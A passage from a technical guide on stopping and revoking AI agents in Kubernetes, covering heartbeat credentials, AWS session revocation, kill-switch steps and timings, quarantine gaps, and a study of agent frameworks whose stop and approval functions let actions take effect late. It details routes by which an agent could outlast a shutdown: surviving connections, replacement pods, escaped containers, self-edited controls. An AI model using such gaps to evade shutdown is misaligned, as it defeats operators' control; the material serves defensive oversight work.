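2. A helper attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the two together with its own key.
3. The receiving service checks the signatures and compares the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It refuses a heartbeat more than 30 seconds old.

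When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the helpers lose access without anyone needing to reach them. They keep access for at most the permitted age plus the interval between heartbeats plus the difference between the clocks. If the clocks differ by up to a second, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds, in which each helper can make up to 410 calls at 10 calls a second. With closely matched clocks, Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

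Deochake also tested this on five agents running GPT-4o-mini. After he killed their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he measured. Agents with heartbeat credentials, on shorter settings, made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so they differed only in how long they could continue. Over the full hour, the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. The paper's claimed 90-fold improvement is also a ratio of durations, 3,600 seconds to 40. Compared with five-minute certificates, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

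#### When the network fails

A receiving service that loses contact with the rest of the system can still enforce the rule, because it needs only a stored public key and a clock. During an outage, a service that asks an issuer about each token must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Deochake writes that OAuth's online check fails open (lets requests through), but an operator can configure a service to refuse them.

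If the helpers lose contact with their parent, the receiving service can't tell this from a shutdown, so healthy agents lose access after about 40 seconds. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work. In his simulation of 100 helpers, losing 10% of heartbeats caused the service to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because a helper has to miss several heartbeats in a row before the service refuses it. But the simulation dropped each message independently, so it didn't model a real outage, which drops all of them together.

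The parent can hand out heartbeats in advance to bridge such gaps. Three extra heartbeats keep a helper working for 30 more seconds during an outage or after a shutdown. Deochake argues that this doesn't weaken safety because an operator can still replace the parent's key. But replacing the key requires telling every receiving service, which brings back the network dependence that heartbeats are supposed to remove.

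A service whose clock is 30 seconds behind accepts heartbeats for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, while one whose clock is ahead may refuse healthy agents. The design also assumes that secure hardware protects the parent's signing key, since anyone who stole it could produce heartbeats indefinitely.

When an operator deletes the pod of a parent that runs under a Kubernetes Deployment, the replacement pod can resume the heartbeats if it has access to the same key. To prevent this, the operator has to stop the Deployment or take away the key. Neither the API server nor the large cloud providers check heartbeats, so operators can use them only at services they control, such as a tool gateway.

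### Cloud sessions that outlive the pod

Deleting the harness pod doesn't cancel the cloud credentials it has already obtained. An AWS role session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the operator allows it, according to a post on the AWS security blog. At 10 calls a second, that is enough time for 36,000 calls in one hour or 432,000 in 12.

Nobody can revoke temporary AWS credentials before they expire, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An operator can therefore cut off a session by denying the credentials all permissions.

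AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes access by attaching a policy to the role. The policy denies every action to sessions that began before a cutoff about 30 seconds after the click. The delay covers sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through AWS's systems. Sessions that begin after the cutoff work normally, so if the operator clicks at 12:00:00 and the agent's client library fetches new credentials at 12:00:40, the agent has access again.

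The operator therefore also has to break the link between the agent's service account and the role, so that the agent can't start new sessions. That change may not take effect at once, so the operator should click the button again a few minutes later to move the cut-off to a later time. If no other workload uses the role, a policy that denies everything regardless of date is simpler and covers both old and new sessions.

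Policy changes can take a few minutes to come into effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. In three minutes, the checkout agent could make 1,800 calls, twice as many as the API server allows after somebody deletes the pod.

The button affects everyone who uses the role, so each agent should have its own role. If agents do share one, an operator can deny a single session by its name or by its source identity, a label that is available only if somebody set it when the session began. The name can change if the session takes on another role, but the source identity stays the same.

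Some access can survive all this. A storage bucket's own policy may still allow the agent in, so AWS tells operators to add an explicit denial there too. If the agent used its session to take on a second role, the operator has to revoke that role's sessions as well. The dated denial also doesn't apply to permanent keys, so an agent with permission to create one could have done so earlier and kept its access. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists such derived credentials, cached permissions and work that another system has already accepted among the things that revoking a token leaves untouched.

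Microsoft and Google also exchange a pod's identity for separate access tokens, but AWS's times and procedures don't apply to them. On any provider, an operator can measure how long a token keeps working after access is revoked by obtaining a token from a test pod, deleting the pod, withdrawing the permission, and repeating a harmless call until the provider refuses it. Repeating the test without withdrawing the permission shows how long the token lasts if nobody intervenes.

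### Certificates that nobody can revoke individually

SPIRE's certificates typically last an hour, according to Deochake, and if renewal is stopped, the current certificate stays valid until it expires. An agent making 10 calls a second could make up to 36,000 calls in that time. If Kubernetes' own pod certificates keep their default lifetime of 24 hours and the receiving service checks nothing else, the maximum rises to 864,000. An attacker would also need the private key, but may have copied it while controlling the pod.

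Services usually check a certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection the agent opened a minute before expiry can stay open long afterwards, unless the service closes connections after a set time.

Some certificate systems publish lists of revoked certificates or answer queries about them. These help only if the receiving services check them, and Deochake puts the resulting delay at hours to days. Blocking the agent's identity at each service is usually faster, but it also blocks every other pod with the same identity, including a clean replacement for the pod under attack.

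An operator can also withdraw the key that signed the credentials. Sidero Labs' *revoke kubernetes access tokens* describes this for Omni, the company's cluster management product. An operator can't revoke a single Omni token, but deleting a signing key invalidates every token it signed. Omni creates a new key periodically and at every restart, so a deletion affects only the tokens signed while that key was in use. The deletion takes effect immediately because every request goes through Omni's proxy, which checks the stored keys. A service with its own copy of the deleted key would keep accepting the tokens until it updated that copy.

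### The cost of very short lifetimes

Tokens that last a few seconds would allow far fewer than the 36,000 calls possible in an hour, but Kubernetes doesn't issue service account tokens for less than ten minutes, so they would have to come from a different issuer. Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewal requests. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold one token and renew it after 80% of its lifetime. The issuer would get about one request every three seconds with one-hour tokens, two a second with ten-minute tokens, and 21 a second with one-minute tokens.

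Checking every call with the issuer creates far more load. If all 1,000 agents made 10 calls a second, the issuer would have to answer 10,000 checks a second, while a limit of 50 operations per credential would reduce this to 200. Each check also delays the call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares online checks with five-minute tokens and finds the extra delay acceptable in most cases, because online checks let an operator revoke a token at short notice. With a five-minute token, the checkout agent could make up to 3,000 calls after its access was revoked.

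Short credential lifetimes also break long tasks. Suppose a tool reads a ten-minute token once, at the start of a 25-minute database repair. The repair fails partway through, and a half-repaired database may be worse than the original fault. The tool can read renewed tokens, but then the agent keeps its access for as long as the tokens are renewed. An alternative is to divide the repair into steps that are each safe to stop after, and request a new credential for each step. Emergency revocation carries the same risk of interrupting work, and AWS warns that people who share a role may lose unsaved work.

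An outage of the token issuer eventually stops every agent that depends on it. Agents that renew at 80% of their token's lifetime have between 20% and 100% of that lifetime left when the outage begins. With one-hour tokens, the first agents lose access after 12 minutes and the last after an hour. With ten-minute tokens, the first lose access after two minutes and the last after ten. A five-minute outage would therefore stop no agents with one-hour tokens, but it would stop more than a third of those with ten-minute tokens if their renewals are evenly spread. When the issuer recovers, the stopped agents all request tokens at once and can overload it unless each first waits a random amount of time.

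An agent should often stop when nobody can confirm its authority, but for the checkout agent, the outage may be part of the incident it should help with. Losing its Kubernetes tokens for the API server matters little, because the API server issues those tokens and a restart is impossible without it. Losing access to the tool gateway or the incident tracker matters more, so a lifetime of ten minutes may be better than one minute for the gateway and tracker tokens.

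An operator can also lower the call rate, which puts no extra load on the issuer. If the gateway allows the checkout agent one change a minute, the agent can make about 60 changes in an hour of unwanted access instead of 36,000. It can still read logs at 10 calls a second, so this does little to stop it from copying customer records. Reads need a separate limit, based on the most records the agent should need for one incident.

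## Kill switches: stopping an agent inside the cluster

If the checkout agent starts copying customer records, the on-call engineer can't wait an hour for its tokens to expire, and deleting its pod may just make Kubernetes start another. A kill switch is a prepared procedure that stops an agent and withdraws its access in an emergency. Podala Narasimha describes it as a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's service account and cloud bindings, scales the agent to zero, cuts off its network and ends its sessions at the tool gateway. He doesn't specify the order of these steps or any timings, and his list leaves out saving evidence and checking that the process has ended.

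### What each action stops

Assume that the checkout agent's harness runs under a Deployment named `checkout-agent` in the namespace `agents`. An engineer, or a script that the engineer starts, can take these actions against it:

| Action | What it stops | When it takes effect | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new pods | Replacements for the agent's pod | Once the API server has loaded the rule | The running pod |
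| Close gateway access | Tool calls through the gateway | At the next call, if the gateway checks every call | Calls the gateway has already forwarded |
| Remove role and cloud bindings | New requests to the API server, new cloud sessions | Quickly at the API server, within minutes at a cloud provider | Open log streams, existing cloud sessions |
| Quarantine the pod | New network connections | Once the network plugin applies the policy | Open connections, with some plugins |
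| Freeze the process | The agent's own computation | Immediately, once somebody has access to the node | Work the agent has started elsewhere |
| Delete the pod | The process | Within about 30 seconds by default | Work the agent has started elsewhere |

The simplest way to block new pods is to delete the agent's service account, because Kubernetes refuses to create a pod whose account doesn't exist. This also invalidates the agent's tokens at the API server. For a temporary stop, an admission policy is easier to reverse. The operator installs this one in advance and creates its binding only in an emergency:

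```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: stop-checkout-agent
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.namespace != 'agents' ||
      !has(object.spec.serviceAccountName) ||
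      object.spec.serviceAccountName != 'checkout-agent'
    message: the checkout agent is under emergency shutdown
```

The rule also covers pods that controllers create, because controllers send their requests through the API server too. It doesn't cover pods under other accounts. If the agent had permission to create pods, the engineer should therefore block all new pods in the namespace, which also prevents other agents there from starting.

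`kubectl cordon` is a poor kill switch. It stops the scheduler from placing new pods on a node, but according to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it doesn't affect pods that are already running there. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* explains that a pod whose specification names a node bypasses the scheduler, so it can also get around restrictions on scheduling.

The engineer should block the agent's identity at the gateway, because an agent that loses only its session can open another. The gateway should also cancel any calls waiting for approval. Otherwise, a colleague who hasn't heard about the shutdown could still approve one.

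Kubernetes has no command for freezing a running container, so an operator has to freeze it on the node through the container runtime. The frozen process stops executing but stays in memory, where an investigator can copy it. A liveness probe, a regular health check by the kubelet, can cause the container to restart before the investigator copies the memory, because the frozen process fails the check. The operator can't remove the probe from a running pod, so pods that may need to be frozen shouldn't have one.

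Before deleting the pod, the engineer should save its specification, logs and files, because its temporary storage is deleted with it. A copy of the pod's memory may contain tokens and customer data, so it needs strict protection.

### Deleting a pod, second by second

Suppose the engineer deletes the harness pod at 12:00:00 with the default grace period of 30 seconds. Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* describes the sequence:

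1. The API server marks the pod as terminating and records when its grace period ends.
2. The kubelet runs the pod's `preStop` hook, if it has one. This is a command that runs inside the container before shutdown.
3. The container runtime sends the TERM signal, a request to exit, to the main process in each container.
4. Meanwhile, the Deployment's controllers stop counting the pod and create a replacement.
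5. At 12:00:30, the runtime sends the KILL signal to every process still running in the pod. A process can't ignore KILL.
6. The kubelet confirms that the pod has ended, and the API server deletes its record.

The harness can keep working until KILL arrives. At 10 calls a second, it can make 300 more calls. This can happen even if the harness isn't malicious, because Linux discards TERM for a container's main process unless the program has code to handle it.

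The 30-second grace period can also be extended. If a `preStop` hook is still running when it ends, the kubelet allows two more seconds. If the kubelet restarts while waiting, the full grace period begins again. A restart after 25 seconds would give the agent 55 seconds in total, enough for 550 calls.

Sidecars (helper containers) receive TERM only after the main containers have ended. If the agent's credential proxy runs as a sidecar, it can keep adding secrets to the agent's requests during the grace period.

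An engineer can shorten the wait without giving up the confirmation:

```bash
kubectl delete pod <pod> --namespace agents --grace-period=1
```

The process now has one second before KILL, and the API server still keeps the record until the kubelet confirms termination. But a harness halfway through a write has no time to finish it. A well-built harness starts no new actions after TERM and uses the grace period only to complete the current one.

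Engineers sometimes clear a whole node with `kubectl drain`. This command respects disruption budgets, which keep a minimum number of pods running, so a budget can delay the shutdown. Deleting a pod directly bypasses these budgets.

### Forced deletion

With `--grace-period=0 --force`, the API server deletes the pod's record without waiting for the kubelet. If the node is healthy, the kubelet still kills the container after a short grace period. If the node is out of contact, the kubelet never receives the instruction, and Kubernetes warns that the container may keep running indefinitely.

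The engineer then sees an empty list of pods and may think the agent has stopped. The list can be even more misleading if the pod belongs to a StatefulSet, a controller for pods with fixed names. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, a forced deletion frees the pod's name at once, so the controller can start a second pod under that name while the first is still running.

In an emergency, a forced deletion makes the API server reject the pod's token as soon as the pod's record is gone, without the usual delay of up to 90 seconds. But deleting the service account also invalidates the token, and it leaves the pod's record in place. Forced deletion is better kept for cleaning up after somebody has confirmed that the process or the whole machine has stopped.

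### Controllers, finalizers and other bindings

#### A controller starts a replacement

Scaling the Deployment to zero stops its controllers from creating pods, but another program may reverse the change. Teams often keep their configuration in a code repository, and a tool such as Argo CD or Flux makes the cluster match it. If the repository still specifies one copy of the agent, the tool can scale the Deployment back up.

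The same problem affects cloud access. Podala Narasimha recommends managing the link between a service account and its cloud role with a tool such as Crossplane, which can restore the link after the kill switch removes it. The switch therefore has to pause these tools for the agent's records, and somebody has to change the repository before turning the tools back on.

A DaemonSet runs one pod on every node, so an agent deployed this way has no replica count to reduce. To stop the agent, the engineer has to delete the DaemonSet.

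#### A finalizer blocks the deletion

A finalizer on a pod delays the removal of its record but doesn't stop the kubelet from ending its containers. A finalizer on the Deployment is more dangerous because, by default, Kubernetes deletes a Deployment's pods only after the Deployment itself is gone. If the program that removes the finalizer has crashed, the agent keeps running.

To avoid this, the engineer scales the Deployment to zero before deleting it. For a pod record that won't go away, Kubernetes gives a command that clears its finalizers:

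```bash
kubectl patch pod <pod> -p '{"metadata":{"finalizers":null}}'
```

Manually removing a finalizer skips the cleanup it was meant to ensure. If that cleanup would have deleted a cloud key, the key still works, and somebody has to delete it by hand.

#### Another binding still grants access

RBAC has no deny rules, so removing one RoleBinding leaves every permission that the agent has from another. Searching for the agent's name may not find them all. According to Kubernetes, a binding can also name a group, such as `system:serviceaccounts:agents`, which contains every service account in the namespace. This command checks whether the agent can still read logs:

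```bash
kubectl auth can-i get pods --subresource=log \
  --namespace prod-payments \
  --as system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent
```

If the answer is `yes`, the engineer can delete the service account instead of searching for the remaining binding.

An operator who needs a deny rule can add a webhook, an outside service that the API server calls to check each request. Kubernetes' *Authorization* explains that the API server runs its authorizers in order and stops at the first one that approves or denies, so a webhook placed before RBAC can refuse a request that RBAC would allow. Because the API server by default reuses a webhook's approvals for five minutes but its other answers for only 30 seconds, the webhook should only deny requests and leave approvals to RBAC. Members of the group `system:masters` bypass these checks, so no agent's credential should belong to that group. On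 a managed cluster, the provider runs the API server and may not offer this setting.

These steps don't affect a restart token the agent has already obtained from the broker, because that token belongs to `checkout-restarter`. To revoke it, the script has to delete the Secret tied to it. An existing log stream can also stay open, because the API server checks permissions when a request begins.

### Quarantine and open connections

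Quarantine means cutting a running pod off from the network without ending its process. Adding a NetworkPolicy that selects the pod and allows nothing won't do this if other policies already allow the pod some connections. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may make any connection that at least one of its policies allows, so the checkout agent could still reach the gateway and the model.

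The engineer can instead change the labels by which those rules find the pod. Suppose the Deployment selects its pods by `app`, and the network rules select them by `app.kubernetes.io/component`:

```bash
kubectl label pod <pod> --namespace agents --overwrite \
  app=quarantined app.kubernetes.io/component=quarantined
```

After the engineer relabels the pod, the allow rules no longer match it, but the namespace's policy that blocks all traffic by default still does. The pod also no longer belongs to the Deployment, so scaling the Deployment to zero doesn't delete the evidence. But the Deployment's controllers will try to replace the missing pod, so the engineer should block new pods before relabelling. Cilium also has deny rules that override its allow rules, so with Cilium the engineer can block the pod's traffic without relabelling it.

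Even a correct quarantine has gaps. A policy that denies everything is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry most traffic. Some network plugins may let other traffic through, such as the ICMP packets that `ping` uses, and a script can hide data in those. Traffic between a pod and its own node also stays open, so the agent can still contact programs listening on the node.

Kubernetes doesn't specify whether a new network policy closes existing connections, so the behavior depends on the network plugin. If the plugin leaves them open, an agent that is already uploading records can finish the upload. Honchar (2023), in *Cilium Network Policy*, reports that Cilium ended live connections in his test and that another plugin had not. His two policies differed only in version and kind, but the line `egress: - {}` blocks all outgoing traffic in Cilium and allows all of it in a standard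 NetworkPolicy. The other plugin may therefore have left the connections open because its policy allowed them.

An operator can test whether a network policy cuts existing connections by opening a long connection from a harmless pod, relabelling the pod so that the policy applies, and checking whether data still gets through. The Kubernetes API doesn't report when a network plugin has applied a policy, so the test should also measure how long that takes. If connections survive, the operator can close them at the gateway or proxy, or freeze the process.

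### Unreachable nodes

A node can lose contact with the control plane while its pods keep running with internet access. By default, Kubernetes changes the node's status to `Unknown` after 50 seconds without contact, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*. The controller checks each node every 5 seconds, so this can take up to 55 seconds. It normally waits another five minutes before starting to evict the node's pods.

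Eviction doesn't solve the problem, because the kubelet can't receive that deletion either. It can make things worse by leaving two copies of the agent running, since the Deployment's controllers start a replacement on another node. In a cluster of up to 50 nodes, Kubernetes stops evicting pods from a zone once at least 55% of the nodes there are unhealthy.

A quarantine doesn't reach the node either, because the network plugin there can't fetch the new labels. Relabelling can still help at the other end of a connection, because both sides must allow traffic between two pods. If the gateway's policy accepts only pods with the agent label, the gateway's node can block the relabelled pod.

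To cut connections to the outside, the engineer has to act on the machine from outside Kubernetes, either by blocking its traffic with a cloud firewall or by powering it off through the cloud provider. The firewall preserves the machine's memory for investigators but leaves the agent running. Powering the machine off stops the agent for certain, but it also stops every other pod on the node, which is a good reason to give agents their own nodes.

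Once the machine is off, the engineer can add the taint `node.kubernetes.io/out-of-service` to the node. Kubernetes then force-deletes the node's pods, unless they tolerate the taint, and detaches their storage. Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* tells operators to check that the machine is off before adding the taint, and to remove the taint by hand once the node has recovered.

If an agent's pod uses persistent storage, its node is unhealthy and the pod's deletion hasn't succeeded after six minutes, Kubernetes detaches the storage by force. Any process still writing to it may corrupt the data, including evidence. The engineer should power off the machine before the six minutes are up or turn off forced detachment in advance.

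### Confirming on the node that nothing still runs

An empty `kubectl` list shows only that the API server has no record of the agent's pod. An engineer has to check the node to find out whether the process has ended. There, `crictl ps` lists the running containers that the runtime manages for the kubelet. Under Kata, the engineer should also check that the pod's virtual machine is gone.

An agent that escaped from its container may have started another container directly through the runtime, or an ordinary process on the node. The kubelet doesn't manage these, and Kubernetes doesn't count them when it calculates how much of a node is in use. A check that the agent has stopped therefore has to include the runtime's other containers and the node's process list.

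If the agent may have gained full control of the node, the node's tools could return false results, so the engineer should keep a copy of the disk and replace the machine.

### Choosing an order

Closing the agent's gateway access is a good first step in most cases because it takes effect quickly and leaves the pod intact. The order of the remaining steps depends on the type of emergency.

If speed matters most, the engineer blocks new pods, scales the Deployment to zero and deletes the pod with a one-second grace period. This destroys the pod's memory and temporary files, and may interrupt a write. The method suits a runaway restart loop, where the gateway's logs usually contain enough to explain the fault.

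If somebody may have hijacked the agent, the evidence is more valuable, so the engineer blocks new pods, quarantines the agent's pod, freezes it, copies its memory and files, and only then deletes it. The process exists for longer this way, and if the quarantine has a gap, the agent can keep sending data until the engineer freezes it. A hijacked agent could also respond to losing gateway access by deleting files in its pod, so an engineer who can freeze the process within a second or two may prefer to do that first.

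A third approach protects the service: the operator stops giving the agent new tasks and removes its access once it finishes the current one. This avoids leaving a database repair half done, but the operator has to trust the agent for several more minutes. That is reasonable if the agent is only wasting money, but it would be reckless to wait while an agent copies customer records.

### The checkout agent's shutdown in seconds

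Suppose that at 0 seconds the engineer starts a script that follows the evidence-preserving order. In the second case, the node loses contact with the control plane at the same moment but can still reach the gateway and the internet.

| Event | Healthy node | Unreachable node |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses the agent's calls | 1 s | 1 s |
| The script has removed role and cloud bindings | 2 s | 2 s |
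| The API server refuses new pods for the agent | 5 s | 5 s |
| The script has relabelled the pod and scaled the Deployment to zero | 7 s | 7 s |
| The quarantine works on the node | 12 s | Never |
| Kubernetes marks the node `Unknown` | – | Up to 55 s |
| An engineer freezes the process | 40 s | – |
| An engineer has saved memory and files | 100 s | Disk only, after power-off |
| The process ends | 101 s | 120 s, when the machine powers off |
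| An engineer has confirmed the stop | 130 s | 150 s |

The 55-second figure comes from Kubernetes' default settings. On the healthy node, the process ends at 101 seconds because the script deletes the pod at 100 seconds with a one-second grace period. All the other times are assumptions, which an operator should replace with measurements.

In both cases, the agent can make at most 10 calls through the gateway after the script starts. It can make more if it also has an open connection that bypasses the gateway and survives the quarantine. At 10 calls a second, that allows up to 400 calls on the healthy node before the engineer freezes the agent, and up to 1,200 on the unreachable node before the machine powers off. If the script had deleted the pod on the healthy node at 7 seconds without collecting evidence, the process would have ended at 8 seconds, after at most 80 calls.

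If the engineer only deleted the pod, the agent on the healthy node could make 300 calls during its grace period, and its replacement would then carry on with valid credentials. On the unreachable node, the original agent would keep running until the connection came back.

Neither timeline covers an attacker who has copied the agent's cloud credentials to another machine. The attacker keeps access until the provider enforces the denial, which can take a few minutes at AWS. Tasks the agent has queued elsewhere can also continue.

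### Suspending and retiring an agent

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. They aim to separate revocation from deletion, so that an operator can remove an agent's access at once without losing the records of what it did.

Suspending the checkout agent leaves it with no running process and no usable access, but its service account, configuration and files still exist. An operator can reverse this by restoring the bindings and scaling the Deployment back to one replica. Retiring the agent means deleting its service account, cloud role, gateway registration and any secrets that belonged only to it. Its logs and approvals should remain for as long as an investigation or the law requires.

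Suspension is the better response while the cause is unknown, because a false alarm then does little harm. It becomes risky if the operator forgets about it, since a person or another program can start the agent again. One design goal of Agent Sandbox is for a suspended sandbox to resume automatically when it receives a network connection. This would be convenient for an idle agent, but it could also let a single message restart an agent that an engineer had suspended in an emergency. The block on new pods should therefore stay in place for as long as the agent is suspended.

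Restarting an agent does not revoke its access. When a sandbox restarts, NVIDIA's OpenShell invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Anyone who stole the old credentials can no longer use them, but the restarted agent has access again. Before resuming a suspended agent, the operator should check its saved notes for injected instructions.

### A switch that the agent can't alter

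*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a coordinated shutdown for tests of AI agents, in which a controller uses task records to find an agent's related work, cancel it and revoke access. Agents must not be able to modify the records or the controls. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks because it can't identify which ones belong to the agent. For the checkout agent, the operator needs a current list of its pods, sandboxes, accounts, cloud roles and helper agents.

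The agent must not be able to edit its own Deployment, labels or network policies. Podala Narasimha's example admission policy rejects agents' changes to Deployments and StatefulSets in the namespace `agents`, so an agent can't scale itself back up. It doesn't cover labels, network policies or role bindings, so RBAC has to protect those. If the agent may propose changes in the repository that holds the switch's configuration, a careless reviewer could approve one that disables the switch, so the configuration belongs in a repository that the agent can't write to.

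The switch also needs its own credentials. If it shared an account with the agent, revoking the agent's access would disable the switch halfway through the shutdown. If it sent its commands through the agents' gateway, a gateway failure would disable it too. The operator should give the switch a separate account for connecting directly to the API server, and a cloud identity that can power off machines when the API server is down. The operator should store both sets of credentials outside the cluster.

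The switch's account should be able to stop agents and withdraw access, but not to start agents or grant access. Someone who stole its credentials could then cause an outage but not read customer data. Relabelling needs extra care, because permission to edit a pod's labels also lets the account change the pod's container image. An admission policy can limit the account's pod edits to labels.

A kill switch on the agent's own node may fail if the agent takes over that node. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Sentry, a hardware design from NVIDIA, monitors agents from a trust domain separate from the host. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. NVIDIA's figure covers only isolation, so operators can't compare it with the time a full shutdown takes.

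### Testing the switch with a drill

Podala Narasimha calls for a rehearsed kill switch but doesn't describe a rehearsal. An operator can rehearse with a harmless test agent that has the same kinds of access as the real one. Every tenth of a second, the test agent sends a numbered request by each route: through the gateway, to the API server, to a cloud service and over a connection it keeps open to an outside test server. Each receiver records the number and the time.

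The on-call engineer then uses the emergency credentials to trigger the real switch on the test agent. The last request that each receiver accepted shows when that route closed. If the gateway's last entry is 1 second after the start and the outside server's is 45 seconds after, the quarantine isn't closing open connections.

Later drills should include faults, such as cutting the test node off from the control plane, adding a finalizer that no program will remove, granting access through a group binding, or leaving the configuration tool running. The drill fails if a replacement pod starts, if any receiver accepts a request after the agreed limit, or if a process is still running on the node at the end. The drill should also include restoring the agent, because engineers who doubt they can do so may hesitate to stop it.

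The operator should repeat the drill after changing the network plugin, the runtime or the gateway, since each can change the timings. Some drills should be unannounced and run by an engineer who didn't write the script, because finding the emergency credentials may take that person longer than the shutdown itself.

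## Work that continues after the agent has stopped

Podala Narasimha claims that, under complete mediation, revoking an agent's identity is enough to stop it. This seems to conflict with a case in Zhu and Wang's paper on revocation for long-running agents, in which an operator cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the process end, but the agent's work still takes effect afterwards.

### A queued message and a reservation

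In the paper's example, an agent makes a reservation with an outside provider and queues a message. A remote worker later reads the message and turns the reservation into a real change. For instance, the checkout agent might reserve 20 extra cloud machines at 12:00 and queue a message to confirm the order. At 12:01, an engineer cancels the task, revokes the token and kills the pod, and all three steps succeed. At 12:05, the worker reads the message and confirms the order with its own credentials, so the provider has no reason to refuse it.

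The two papers make different assumptions about when an action takes effect. Podala Narasimha's conclusion holds if each effect immediately follows a call that the gateway has checked. Zhu and Wang assume that a system can accept work now and carry it out later. Both rely on complete mediation, but Zhu and Wang require a check where the effect happens, which in the example is the provider. The gateway worked correctly, because the agent still had authority when it made both calls.

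Podala Narasimha's own design produces such leftover work, because a colleague can merge a pull request (a change the agent proposed in a code repository) hours after the agent has stopped. Zhou and Zhang identify retries as another example. If an acknowledgement gets lost, a program may repeat an operation that had already succeeded.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the order, but the worker may also serve other teams. Zhu and Wang therefore look for a way to block only the stopped agent's work.

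### Stop functions in agent frameworks

Some leftover work starts inside the agent's own program. Developers often write agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent loop and offers functions to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

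Each probe was a very small workflow with no live language model, so the result depended only on the framework. Where a real tool would send an email or take a payment, the probe wrote a log entry, so Khan could see when each action took effect and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each probe.

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel action during an approval pause | One branch waits for approval while an action in a parallel branch takes effect | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
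| Repeated action on resume | An action from before the pause runs again after the approval | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
| Late effect after cancellation | The caller sees that the run is cancelled, then the tool's action takes effect | All six frameworks |
| Late effect after a timeout | The caller sees a timeout, then the tool's action takes effect | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

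CrewAI asks for human review only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. Its timeout fails differently, returning the error to the caller only after the overdue work has finished and taken effect. For tools it can't interrupt, the OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem by not allowing a time limit.

The approval failure is the most serious because a rejection can come too late to stop an action. Suppose the checkout agent asks in one turn to restart the service and to send customers a notice, and only the restart needs approval. An engineer who expects the whole run to pause may reject the plan after the notice has already gone out. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did. Reacting faster wouldn't help, because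 the parallel action finishes before the framework accepts a response.

Whether a tool keeps working after cancellation depends on how it runs. A Python tool that runs in a separate thread keeps going after the framework cancels the run. Killing the pod ends the thread, so this failure matters most to operators who rely on the framework's cancel function. A request that has already left the pod can still succeed, whether the operator cancels the run or kills the pod.

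Repeated actions matter more on Kubernetes, where a replacement pod may resume a run from saved progress. Khan reported a LangGraph bug in which a crash while the framework was saving progress made an action repeat on one machine but not on another. Killing a pod during a save could cause the same crash.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a program can resume after a failure. Temporal didn't repeat a completed action. But a parallel action took effect while another branch was waiting for approval, and actions also took effect after cancellations and timeouts. Temporal doesn't guarantee in its documentation that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count the parallel action as a broken guarantee.

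#### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure can happen only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to produce such requests and ran their plans on LangGraph, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

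The test workflow always put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so a run leaked whenever the model grouped its calls in the relevant way. The 215 leaks therefore measure how often these models group calls that way on tasks chosen to encourage it.

In ordinary tasks, models usually make changes one at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When either model grouped actions, the group usually contained only requests for information. None of the 71 batches that included a change needing approval also included a request for information. GPT-4o grouped two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such batches, while Claude never did.

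How often an agent groups changes depends heavily on the task, however. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each called for two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Operations work often has this form. GPT-4o is now an old model, so operators should check their own agents' logs to see how often those agents group changes.

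Khan found 13 public reports of stop functions failing. None described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it, though a user might not notice if this happened.

### Khan's repair: admitting each action once

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program outside the framework that decides whether each action may go ahead. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, contacts it:

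1. The wrapper sends the gate an identifier for the run, a key for the action and a flag for whether the action needs approval. For the customer notice, the key might be `notice:incident-317`.
2. The gate refuses the action if the operator has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released this key in the same run, or if somebody has rejected it.
3. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a signed decision arrives. Otherwise, it releases the action immediately.
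4. The wrapper performs the action only after the gate releases it.
5. When the operator cancels the run, the gate drops every action it is holding for that run and refuses any that arrive later.

When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause. But the gate holds only actions that the operator has marked as needing approval. In the earlier example, if the operator had marked only the restart, the gate would still release the customer notice.

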